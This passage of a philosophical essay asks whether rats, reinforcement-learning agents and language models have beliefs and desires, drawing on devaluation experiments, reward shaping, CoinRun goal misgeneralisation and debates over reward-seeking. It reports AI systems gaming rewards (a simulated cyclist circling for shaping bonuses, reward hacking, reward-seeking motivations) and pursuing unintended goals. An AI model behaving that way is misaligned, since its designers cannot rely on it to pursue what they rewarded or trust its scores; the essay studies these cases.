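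The decline doesn't prove that the rats stopped believing that pressing brings water. Free water may quench their thirst, or it may reinforce whatever else they are doing, such as grooming, which then competes with pressing. Dickinson and Mulatero made these explanations less likely in 1989 by training rats on two actions that earned different foods. Free deliveries of one food reduced the action that earned it more than they reduced the other, whereas competition from grooming should have affected both actions equally. The rats could still have tired of the particular food they were getting free, so it helps to also compare the actions in a test without food.

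### Food that runs away

If an animal believes that an action brings food, it should stop once the action reliably makes it lose the food. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away at twice their speed when they ran towards it and followed them at twice their speed when they retreated. The chicks could reach the food only by running away from it, but they kept running towards it and got food only about 30 per cent of the time.

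Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that the chicks' approach to food fails the first criterion, although running towards food usually looks like a clear case of acting on a belief and a desire. The chicks kept approaching even though this prevented them from getting the food.

The clearest evidence in Heyes and Dickinson's 1995 paper is the record of a single pigeon. The bird had begun to peck at a small visual stimulus that regularly came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked, an arrangement psychologists call an omission schedule. The pecking died away because the stimulus no longer signalled food. Once the bird had stopped, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and the pattern can often continue indefinitely.

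The return of pecking is hard to explain by a belief that pecking brings food. The bird had just received food on trials in which it did not peck. If it were learning about the effects of its own behaviour, those trials should have encouraged it to keep still. The return of pecking makes sense if the bird was learning only that food follows the stimulus, because birds tend to approach and peck at whatever has come before food. The pigeon may even have expected food when the stimulus appeared. But then it pecked because it expected food, not in order to get it, much as a hungry person's mouth waters at the smell of dinner.

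### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The 1995 paper replies to several objections to the criteria from the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. One was that nobody can test a belief in isolation, because if an animal fails to act as we expect, we can always suppose that it had a different desire or some further belief. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and point out that they had themselves warned about the thirsty rats. But they also think that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are too hard to rule out. We can describe a sunflower as wanting to face the sun, or a mimosa as folding its leaves because it thinks something is about to eat it. Unless philosophers and scientists can say when such explanations are unacceptable, nobody should take them literally. This seems right, and it requires only that evidence can count against the claim that an animal has a belief,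 even if no single experiment can refute it.

Allen and Bekoff also proposed that the chicks did believe that approaching brought food, because getting food 30 per cent of the time was enough to sustain the belief. The pigeon's record is good evidence against applying this explanation to omission schedules in general. A belief that survives on occasional success would explain steady pecking, but not why a pigeon stops pecking and then resumes after a run of trials without pecking. The record is weaker evidence about the chicks, since one pigeon's cycles don't show that the chicks behaved the same way.

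Their other objection was that beliefs and desires need not affect behaviour through reasoning about means and ends. A woman who believes she has offended her host may blush, although blushing gets her nothing she wants. An animal's behaviour could also be a sign of a belief without being a rational response to it. Heyes and Dickinson reply that we would then have no way to tell which behaviour comes from states with content. A predator may have a "search image" of its prey and a bee may have a map, but we can't know that these represent anything to the animal unless they guide behaviour that is rational given what they represent. Natural selection can also make a reflex look rational in normal surroundings, so experimenters have to test animals in abnormal ones.

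This reply explains why instrumental actions are especially good evidence, but it doesn't show that they are the only evidence. We know that the blushing woman believes she has been rude partly from other things she does, such as apologising, and the blush then confirms it.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, doubts that a criterion should be fixed yet. He compares intentionality to gold. Chemists began with rough signs, such as colour and density, and learned what gold is by comparing many samples. Defining gold by those signs would have settled in advance a question that needed research. He suggests that psychologists treat each philosophical theory as a source of experiments and find out which of them group animals usefully.

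One such theory counts a representation as intentional if the creature can distinguish what it represents from how things are. Allen illustrates this with a report about vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. When the mother was later released, her aggression towards a male depended on what she had seen. After a few such experiences, males that found a one-way mirror in the cage paid less attention to the infant than to the mirror, which they examined at length. They may have suspected that someone was watching even though nobody seemed to be. Allen admits that the evidence is anecdotal, and the males might just have learned that aggression follows a mirror. Still, his proposal gives experimenters something to test for besides the effects of devaluation.

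### Bennett's criterion

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett also wanted a rule for when not to attribute beliefs to an animal, but he looked for it in how varied the animal's behaviour is. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We gain nothing by saying that it wants food and thinks this is how to get it, because every case involves the same kind of stimulus and the same kind of movement.

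An animal might dig after one smell, climb after another, keep still when it hears a rustle and run when it sees something small. These situations may have no sight, sound or smell in common. If they are alike in giving the animal evidence that some action can get it food, and it takes that action, we are entitled to say that it acts because it wants food and thinks the action will bring it. This allows for mistakes, since a situation where the animal can't get food can still belong to the group by resembling others where it could have.

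In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses this "unity condition" to explain why it is wrong to credit a thermostat with beliefs. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this one mechanical rule covers everything we might explain by saying that it does what it can to keep the room near 68. The condition concerns whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone has found it. This avoids Dennett's problem that a rat might lose its beliefs when physiologists learned to predict its behaviour by other means.

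Bennett also answers the worry, which arose in Jay's case, that we can save any ascription of belief by adjusting the desire. He requires the ascribed beliefs to depend systematically on what the animal can sense, and the ascribed desires to stay much the same unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them.

Outcome devaluation reveals more variety in a trained rat that at first looks like the animal with the tentacles because it responds to one light with one movement. Illness can stop the rat from pressing for a food, and so can eating its fill of that food. These have little in common as stimuli, but each makes the food less worth having. A rat that passes the devaluation test therefore shows some of the unity that Bennett was looking for, though in what it wants rather than in what it senses.

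Bennett's criterion contrasts stimuli that are alike to the senses with situations that give the animal similar evidence, which leaves out stimuli that share only a history of reward. Suppose we train a pigeon to peck at a red light, then a triangle, then a flickering dot, by following each with food. If the bird pecks at them even on an omission schedule, where pecking loses the food, it isn't doing what it thinks will bring food. The stimuli don't look alike, and nothing in the bird's behaviour shows that it takes them as evidence that pecking brings food. Bennett could require the animal to respond sensibly to situations it has not been trained on, or he could point out that "it does what it thinks will bring food" makes the wrong prediction on the omission schedule. Either addition would bring his criterion closer to an experimental test.

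Heyes and Dickinson hold that beliefs and desires cause actions, whereas Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, leaves open whether an ascription of belief describes a state inside the animal or only a complex pattern in its behaviour. He imagines finding that thousands of separate mechanisms produce the pattern and that nothing in the animal corresponds to the belief as a whole. Even then, he is sometimes strongly inclined to ascribe the belief. Such an arrangement is less plausible in a rat that passes the devaluation test, because the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the pellets.

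### A representation or a proposition?

The rat can combine the two lessons only if training at the lever left it with a state that concerns these pellets in particular, and the illness affected that state or another one connected to it. This is good evidence that the rat represents the outcome, contrary to the simplest theory of habit, but weaker evidence that it has the thought we express by "pressing brings pellets".

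A chain of associations might be enough to stop the rat from pressing. Starting to press could call up a memory of the pellets, and the memory could call up disgust, which could stop the press. Nothing in this chain represents pressing as the *cause* of the pellets. The rat would behave the same way if pressing merely reminded it of them. Associations of this kind can differ in strength but have no obvious truth conditions, although the memory they call up can lead the rat to expect pellets that don't come. Contingency experiments help a little, because they show that rats respond to whether pressing improves their chances of getting food, not just to how often food follows a press. But theorists can often explain that by competing associations too.

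Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tried to test for causal understanding more directly in 2006. Their rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the light came before food. A rat that hears the tone might infer that the light has come on and that food is coming. Some rats were then given a new lever that sounded the tone. When they pressed it, they looked for food less than rats that merely heard the tone, as if they realised that their press, and not the light, had caused the tone. Dwyer, Starns and Honey argued in 2009 that pressing the lever may simply have interfered with looking for food.

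Polack, McConnell and Miller (2013) assumed that an animal's pressing is goal-directed if it changes to suit the animal's motivation, and that goal-directed pressing indicates causal knowledge. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that this assumption skips the question of whether the animal treats its press as an intervention in the world. Their objection also applies to anyone who infers directly from a successful devaluation test that an animal has a belief about causes.

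Perhaps we don't have to choose between an association and a full propositional attitude. Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that no single model of explanation fits every purposive action. Hurley proposes in *Making sense of animals* that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". On this view, an animal can act for its own reasons, and be mistaken about them, even if it can't use those reasons in other contexts or for other purposes. Hurley's account fits a rat that stops working for a food that made it ill, whether or not we accept Davidson's view that belief requires language.

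To have a belief like a person's, a rat would have to do more than pass the devaluation test. A woman who believes that the corner shop sells oysters can use this belief to buy some, direct a stranger, win a bet or work out why the street smells of the sea. To pass the test, a rat has to use what it has learned about the lever in only one way, by pressing less when it no longer wants what pressing used to bring.

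## Do reinforcement-learning agents have beliefs and desires?

Psychologists have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it expects food when it presses a lever, but we can look up every number an artificial agent stores. Programmers can also build one agent that passes the outcome devaluation test and another that fails it, and compare what they store.

### Learning from a number

In reinforcement learning, a program interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives the current state and outputs an action. It then receives a new state, which depends partly on the action, and a reward, which is a single number. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Computer scientists call such a program an "agent", but calling it that doesn't settle whether it has beliefs or desires.

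Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Its input was the pixels on the screen and its reward was the score. DQN relies on a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, the method corrects the estimate:

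$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines the size of each correction. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate.

Suppose we simulate the rat. At the lever it can groom, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial, or press, which earns 0 and takes it to a tray containing a pellet. At the tray it can eat, which earns 10, or leave, which earns 0. Either action ends the trial. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at 0.

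On the first trial the agent happens to press and then eat. The press changes nothing, because it earned 0 and led to a state where every estimate was still 0. Eating raises the estimate for eating from 0 to 5. When the agent presses on the second trial, the update is

$$Q(\text{lever},\text{press}) = 0 + 0.5\,[\,0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0\,] = 2.25$$

The estimate for pressing has gone up, even though pressing has never been immediately rewarded, because it leads to a state where a valuable action is available. The estimate reaches 4.5 on the third trial. If the agent tries every action often enough, its estimates approach 10 for eating, 9 for pressing and 1 for grooming, so an agent that picks the available action with the highest estimate will press.

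The reward is only a number that the training process uses. It is a reward for eating because the programmer attached it to eating, and the arithmetic would be the same if the 10 stood for points in a game or the sale of a book. The number strengthens behaviour because someone wrote the update that way, whereas experimenters had to discover that pellets strengthen a hungry rat's pressing.

### Devaluation in two kinds of agent

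Now we spoil the pellets by placing the agent directly at the tray several times and giving it a reward of −5 whenever it eats. Its estimate for eating falls to about −5, so its best option at the tray is to leave, which earns 0. Then we put it back at the lever with the dispenser empty, as in the experiments on rats.

The agent hasn't pressed since the pellets changed, so its estimate for pressing is still 9 and it presses. Each press now leads to an empty tray, which is worth 0, so the estimate halves each time, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and 0.5625. After four presses it is below the estimate for grooming, and the agent stops. An agent whose pellets we had never spoiled would go through the same numbers in this test, so devaluation has made no difference to the first agent's pressing, which is how psychologists recognise a habit.

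Another kind of agent stores two tables, one of what each action leads to and one of how much reward to expect in each state. Butlin's example is an algorithm called R-Max, which looks a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the expected rewards of every sequence of actions, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Before devaluation, such an agent in our chamber calculates that pressing is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and presses. Afterwards the calculation is

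$$0.9 \times \max(-5,\,0) = 0$$

which is less than the 1 it gets for grooming. It grooms on the first trial, without having to press again to find out. Computer scientists call this agent model-based, because it uses a model of its environment, and the first one model-free.

An agent can also pass the test without looking ahead when it chooses. DQN stores its past moves and later retrains on them. If our first agent replayed its old moves from lever to tray after we had spoiled the pellets, its estimate for pressing would drop before it returned to the lever. So passing the test shows that an agent has combined stored information about where pressing leads with the new value of the pellets, but it doesn't show when the agent did so.

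The agent that predicts outcomes is a better candidate for having beliefs and desires, because it stores the probability of an outcome and its value in separate tables, and one can change while the other stays the same. The other agent combines them in one number, so an estimate of 4.5 for pressing could reflect a certain pellet worth 5 or a one-in-two chance of a pellet worth 10. When Jay stayed away from the party, we couldn't tell from his choice how sure he was that Sally would come and how much he minded, but these were still two different things. The agent that stores only action values has no such distinction.

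Its table of outcomes works much like a belief. The entry for pressing represents that a pellet will be in the tray, and it is false when the dispenser jams. The other agent's estimate for pressing can also be wrong, since 9 is far too high once the pellets are spoiled. But the error is about an amount of reward, and nothing in the estimate represents a pellet.

The case for desires is weaker. The table of rewards records how much reward to expect from an outcome, and it has a belief's direction of fit, because the agent corrects an inaccurate entry rather than changing the world to match it. The nearest thing to a desire is the table together with the rule of choosing the highest total. We could say that the agent wants pellets, because a high entry for pellets leads it to get them, or that it wants reward and believes that pellets bring reward. In our chamber, both descriptions predict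 the same behaviour.

### Butlin on artificial agency

Butlin asks the more basic question of which programs are agents. He argues that Dretske's theory, on which learning gives an inner state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates, counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned from labelled examples. Some of its inner patterns occur in response to pandas, and training connected them to the output "panda" because they indicated pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. It performs a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

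In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. During training it received the correct answer after every picture, and its own answers did not affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to produce an output because of what that output would make possible later. Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour, as when our agent's estimate for pressing rose to 2.25. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that is influenced by how outputs affect later inputs and functions to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode.

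Both of our simulated rats are agents by Butlin's criterion. So is a program that plays many complete episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing where its actions lead. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Butlin's criterion and the devaluation test can therefore give opposite results, since the planner would stop pressing for spoiled pellets if someone updated its rewards, while the agent with stored values keeps pressing.

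So meeting Butlin's criterion is not enough for belief and desire, and he doesn't claim that it is. His later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) distinguishes minimal agency from a further form found in systems that search forward through a model of the environment. He thinks we may reasonably call what these systems do "action for reasons". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, identifying it with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This seems to exclude the agent with stored values. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", since everyone can accept that the two simulated rats work differently.

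Butlin's criterion also depends on history. We could record everything a reinforcement-learning agent does and train a second program to copy it from labelled examples, as AlexNet learned its categories. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs, and he accepts that Swampman, likewise, would not be an agent when he first appears. This is defensible if being an agent means having goals set by a history of learning. But a good enough copy might contain the same two tables as the original, and it would then stop pressing for spoiled pellets just as promptly. It's hard to see why the original's table should represent pellets and the copy's should not, unless we already accept a historical theory of content.

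### Many rewards, one best policy

Quite different rewards can favour the same behaviour, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this is so. This is a difficulty for the view that an agent's desires are simply its reward, which would let us learn what the agent wants by reading the program that trained it.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the paper's result with a bicycle on a short track. The track has four places in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a programmer might add a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row. Added rewards that guide the learner like this are called shaping rewards.

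| Reward scheme | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back again | Straight from start to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Everything doubled | −2 | −2 | −4 | 194 |
| Bonus of 3 for each move forward | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Same bonus, and a penalty of 3 for each move back | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus alone, the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a case of this in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Under the other three schemes, the best policy is to go straight to the goal.

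The last scheme works because the bonuses and penalties come from a potential, a number $\Phi(s)$ that the programmer assigns to each place. The four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the extra rewards along any route add up to the potential of its last place minus that of its first. Every route from the start to the goal therefore gains 9, however long it is, and the best route remains the best. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best, in any environment. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any other addition might change which policies are best, apart from one that only rescales the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability* (2022)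 characterises every change in reward that leaves the best policies the same in a given task.

Even a full record of an agent's behaviour during training may not show which reward it received. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based shaping reward makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without one whose initial value estimates are set to the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two agents behave indistinguishably. For example, an agent that gets a shaping reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal would ride in the same way as one that is rewarded only for arriving but starts with the matching estimates. The first agent's riding therefore doesn't show that it wants to make progress as well as to arrive.

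### The coin at the end of the level

The shaping result concerns agents that have found the best policy. An agent can also do well throughout training and then turn out to pursue something other than what earned the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this experimentally and called it goal misgeneralisation.

Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the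 level.

Reynolds's pigeons faced a similar ambiguity in training, since red and the triangle always appeared together. For the agent, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour either. The result depended on which was easier for the network to learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

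To test whether the agent wanted to reach the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it seems to have learned to move right, not to reach the wall. Its network had been trained together with a second part, a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead to guide the training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic therefore gave a high value to a place that the agent ran past, and neither had learned to value the coin.

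Another of their experiments is better evidence of a goal, since a tendency to run right and jump over things might be only a habit. They trained an agent on mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and found its way to that corner. Each maze required different turns, so no fixed sequence of movements would have worked. In a third experiment, an agent that had learned to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

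Later researchers confirmed the coin result and looked for remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) described an agent that trained first with the coin always at the end, then on levels with the coin elsewhere and no information about reward. This agent reportedly generalised to the coin. The experiment is now a standard illustration, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, begin with it when they introduce a method for measuring whether a model seeks reward.

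### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

The coin agent was trained to maximise reward but didn't pursue what earned it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect trained agents to pursue reward itself either. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

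Turner argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, so he compares it to a chisel that carves the agent's network. A sculptor's chisel shapes a statue without being what the statue depicts. Suppose our chamber has a second lever that adds 10 to the reward but delivers no pellet. An agent with stored values that has never pressed this lever estimates the value of pressing it at 0, so it will keep working for pellets, even though the second lever would bring more reward at once. If it does press the lever by chance, the updates will make it press again, but that would result from its training, not from an earlier desire for reward.

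The strongest reply is that some agents choose actions by the reward they predict. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an internet forum, attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Our predicting agent is an example. Once its tables include the second lever, it calculates that this lever is worth 10 and pressing for a pellet is worth 9, so it gives up the pellets. It is then a reward optimiser by Turner's own definition. If its model could generalise from other levers, it might switch before ever touching the new one.

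Turner has since added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and include the method that trained the coin agent. Within that limit, the point about what reward does is sound, though the title is broader than the argument supports. But the reply doesn't show that every agent that looks ahead wants reward. A chess program may search for positions in which it has won, but unless its model includes the number its programmers use to record a win, it can't prefer that number to winning.

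Turner's argument also does not rule out that a policy-gradient method could produce an agent that seeks reward. If an agent can represent reward, pursuing reward and pursuing the coin might earn the same reward during training, so training could produce either motivation. Turner's later defence of the essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, adds that different motivations can produce identical behaviour and that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI system took a particular action. This is a reason not to infer a desire for reward from high scores, but it is also a reason not to infer that the desire is absent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking have begun to appear, and warns that several similar motivations are at least as plausible.

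Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, from a success metric, which is used to measure how well the agent does. Reward was the success metric for training the maze agent, and the upper right corner seems to have been the agent's target state. If an agent stops learning when training ends, only the target state guides its behaviour after that. An animal keeps learning, so both affect its behaviour throughout its life.

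Schroeder's theory holds that a desire is a representation that drives the reward signal. It fits these agents badly for a similar reason. A rat's own brain produces the signal when the rat tastes a pellet, but in CoinRun the game produces it when the character touches the coin, whether or not anything in the agent represents coins.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward that an agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) made it precise enough to prove when it holds. Their result doesn't imply that to have a goal is to want reward, though the hypothesis might seem to.

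They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The hypothesis is true of a goal if some way of attaching a reward to each step ranks everything as the preferences do. In their theorem, this is possible if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

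- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom concerns time. It requires that putting the same step $t$ before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1. If all five hold, there is a utility $u$ such that

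$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$.

Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose someone likes variety, so she prefers sugar after a pellet and a pellet after sugar. If the reward for each food is fixed, the first preference requires $r(\text{sugar}) > r(\text{pellet})$ and the second requires $r(\text{pellet}) > r(\text{sugar})$, which is impossible. We can repair this by including the last food she ate in what she observes, since the reward can then depend on it. Failures of completeness are harder to repair. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good, and a reward can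 express only the second.

In the theorem, a reward that fits a full set of preferences is unique except for its scale. Those preferences cover every possible history and gamble, including ones that no policy could produce in a particular environment. The best policy on the bicycle's track reveals very few of these preferences, so the theorem is consistent with the shaping result, where very different rewards had the same best policy.

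Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two cases that are easily confused. In one, the preferences belong to the agent, which can work out the reward from its own observations. In the other, they belong to a designer, who sends rewards to the agent so that it will act as the designer prefers. In either case, the theorem establishes which goals a reward can express, but not what goal an agent will have after training on that reward. In the coin experiment, the designers wanted the character to get the coin, and a reward of 10 expressed that goal perfectly, but the agent still ran past the coin.

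### Looking for goals and plans

If neither the reward nor the designer's intentions determine what an agent wants, we have to study the agent. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to do this from its behaviour alone, by comparing two explanations of a path. One treats the system as pursuing some goal, without assuming which. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed set of responses to what is in front of it. If $\tau$ is the path and we start with no preference between the explanations, the probability that it belongs to a goal-directed agent is

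$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's former location scored 0.9999, as high as a path to the real goal. A path that wandered at random until it reached a familiar route scored about 0.07. The measure therefore distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. It is close to a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance and has a similar weakness, since the score depends on which goals and devices the researcher includes. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

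*Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical method and applies it to agents in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and to records of human driving. The researcher sorts situations into types that people can understand, such as "near the delivery area", and estimates from observation how often the agent takes each action in each type and what happens next. The researcher then proposes desires the agent might have and calculates how likely it is to fulfil each one from its current situation. If the probability passes a chosen threshold, the method attributes an intention to the agent.

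Suppose that from the middle of a level the coin agent reaches the right-hand end in 95 runs out of 100 and touches a randomly placed coin in 20. With a threshold of one half, the method would attribute to it an intention to reach the end but not an intention to get the coin. On the training levels, both probabilities would be 95 per cent, so the method would attribute both intentions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that the desires are the human observer's hypotheses. Their method measures how much of the behaviour these hypotheses explain and how often the agent carries out the intentions attributed to it, which is a real advance on telling a plausible story. But the method has no access to the agent's internal states, so it can't show that any of those states is a desire.

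Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a stricter standard, on which an artificial agent's actions should be grounded in beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a model of the world, and be traceable to their causes. It is doubtful at best that the coin agent's running meets this standard, since nobody has found a model of the world behind it.

Researchers have had some success in finding such states in other trained agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues examined an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels in its network that track the cheese's location, and they could partly steer the agent towards a place of their choosing by altering them. This agent therefore had internal states about the cheese that affected where it went.

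In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead. Yet simple classifiers trained on its network's activity could predict which way it would push a box from a given square. When the researchers edited the activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to take that route. Its plans also improved when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

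These findings weaken the contrast between the two simulated rats, because a model-free method can evidently produce an agent that works out in advance what it will do. They are also better evidence than behaviour alone, because the Sokoban agent's internal state represents a push that hasn't happened yet, and changing the state changes the push. This is much of what we would expect of an intention. The findings don't settle what the agent wants, because its plans would look the same whether it wanted boxes on marked squares or the reward that came with them.

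## Do language models trained with reward believe and want things?

Reward shaped almost everything the Sokoban agent learned. But before a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) receives any reward, it learns to predict text written by people, and that text is full of sentences about what people believe and want.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage, such as "New Orleans is in", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In fine-tuning, the model typically writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also use rewards that a program can compute, for instance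 by checking whether code passes a set of tests.

In its simplest form, a reward $R$ for the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ changes the model's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, in proportion to

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The part after $R$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and $R$ is a single number for the whole response. Suppose one response begins "The user wants a quick fix" and another begins "I think the test is wrong", but both continue with the same passing code and earn a reward of 1. Training makes each response more likely, including its opening remark, but nothing in the reward concerns users or mistaken tests. The model can write such remarks because it learned from text in which people make them. No reward could have led the simulated rat to produce a that-clause.

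A model can express a belief or desire without having it. If we say that a coding model "believes that the test is wrong", we might mean that it writes this, or would if asked. We might mean that one of its inner states represents the test as wrong. Or we might mean only that we can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it believes this, as in Dennett's intentional stance. In people these usually go together, but a model asked to play a flat-earther will write that the earth is flat and may still plan a sensible flight from London to Sydney.

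### The party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make the case for attributing beliefs and desires using "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a memory. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a backstory and a "memory stream" of English sentences about what has happened to it. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the whole town inviting people and asking what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

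Most philosophical theories of belief and desire seem to apply to this resident. Robert Stalnaker defines each attitude in terms of the other. Someone desires an outcome if she is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is disposed to act in ways that would get her what she wants if that belief and her others were true. The resident planning the party has both kinds of disposition. Fodor required states that are true or false, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The English sentences in the resident's memory appear to meet all three conditions, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that its language of thought is English.

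Some accounts of belief and desire may exclude language models. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the marks of belief, so on his view an agent without experience is at best a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that can't feel anything has no desires. And if belief is whatever plays a role that psychologists discover in human minds, a program organised very differently may not have beliefs.

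The agreement among the other theories is impressive, but it depends heavily on the program around the language model. Park's team wrote the goal into the backstory and wrote the code that passes it to the planner, so reward did not produce this desire. The sentences in the memory mean something in English whether or not the agent understands them, as the sentences in a diary do. Whether they are the agent's own beliefs depends on what the language model does with them, so we still have to examine the model.

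### "Sequence prediction"

The best-known argument against language models having beliefs comes from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who says a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein quote him and reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for holding true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth helped them leave descendants. A model might similarly keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text.

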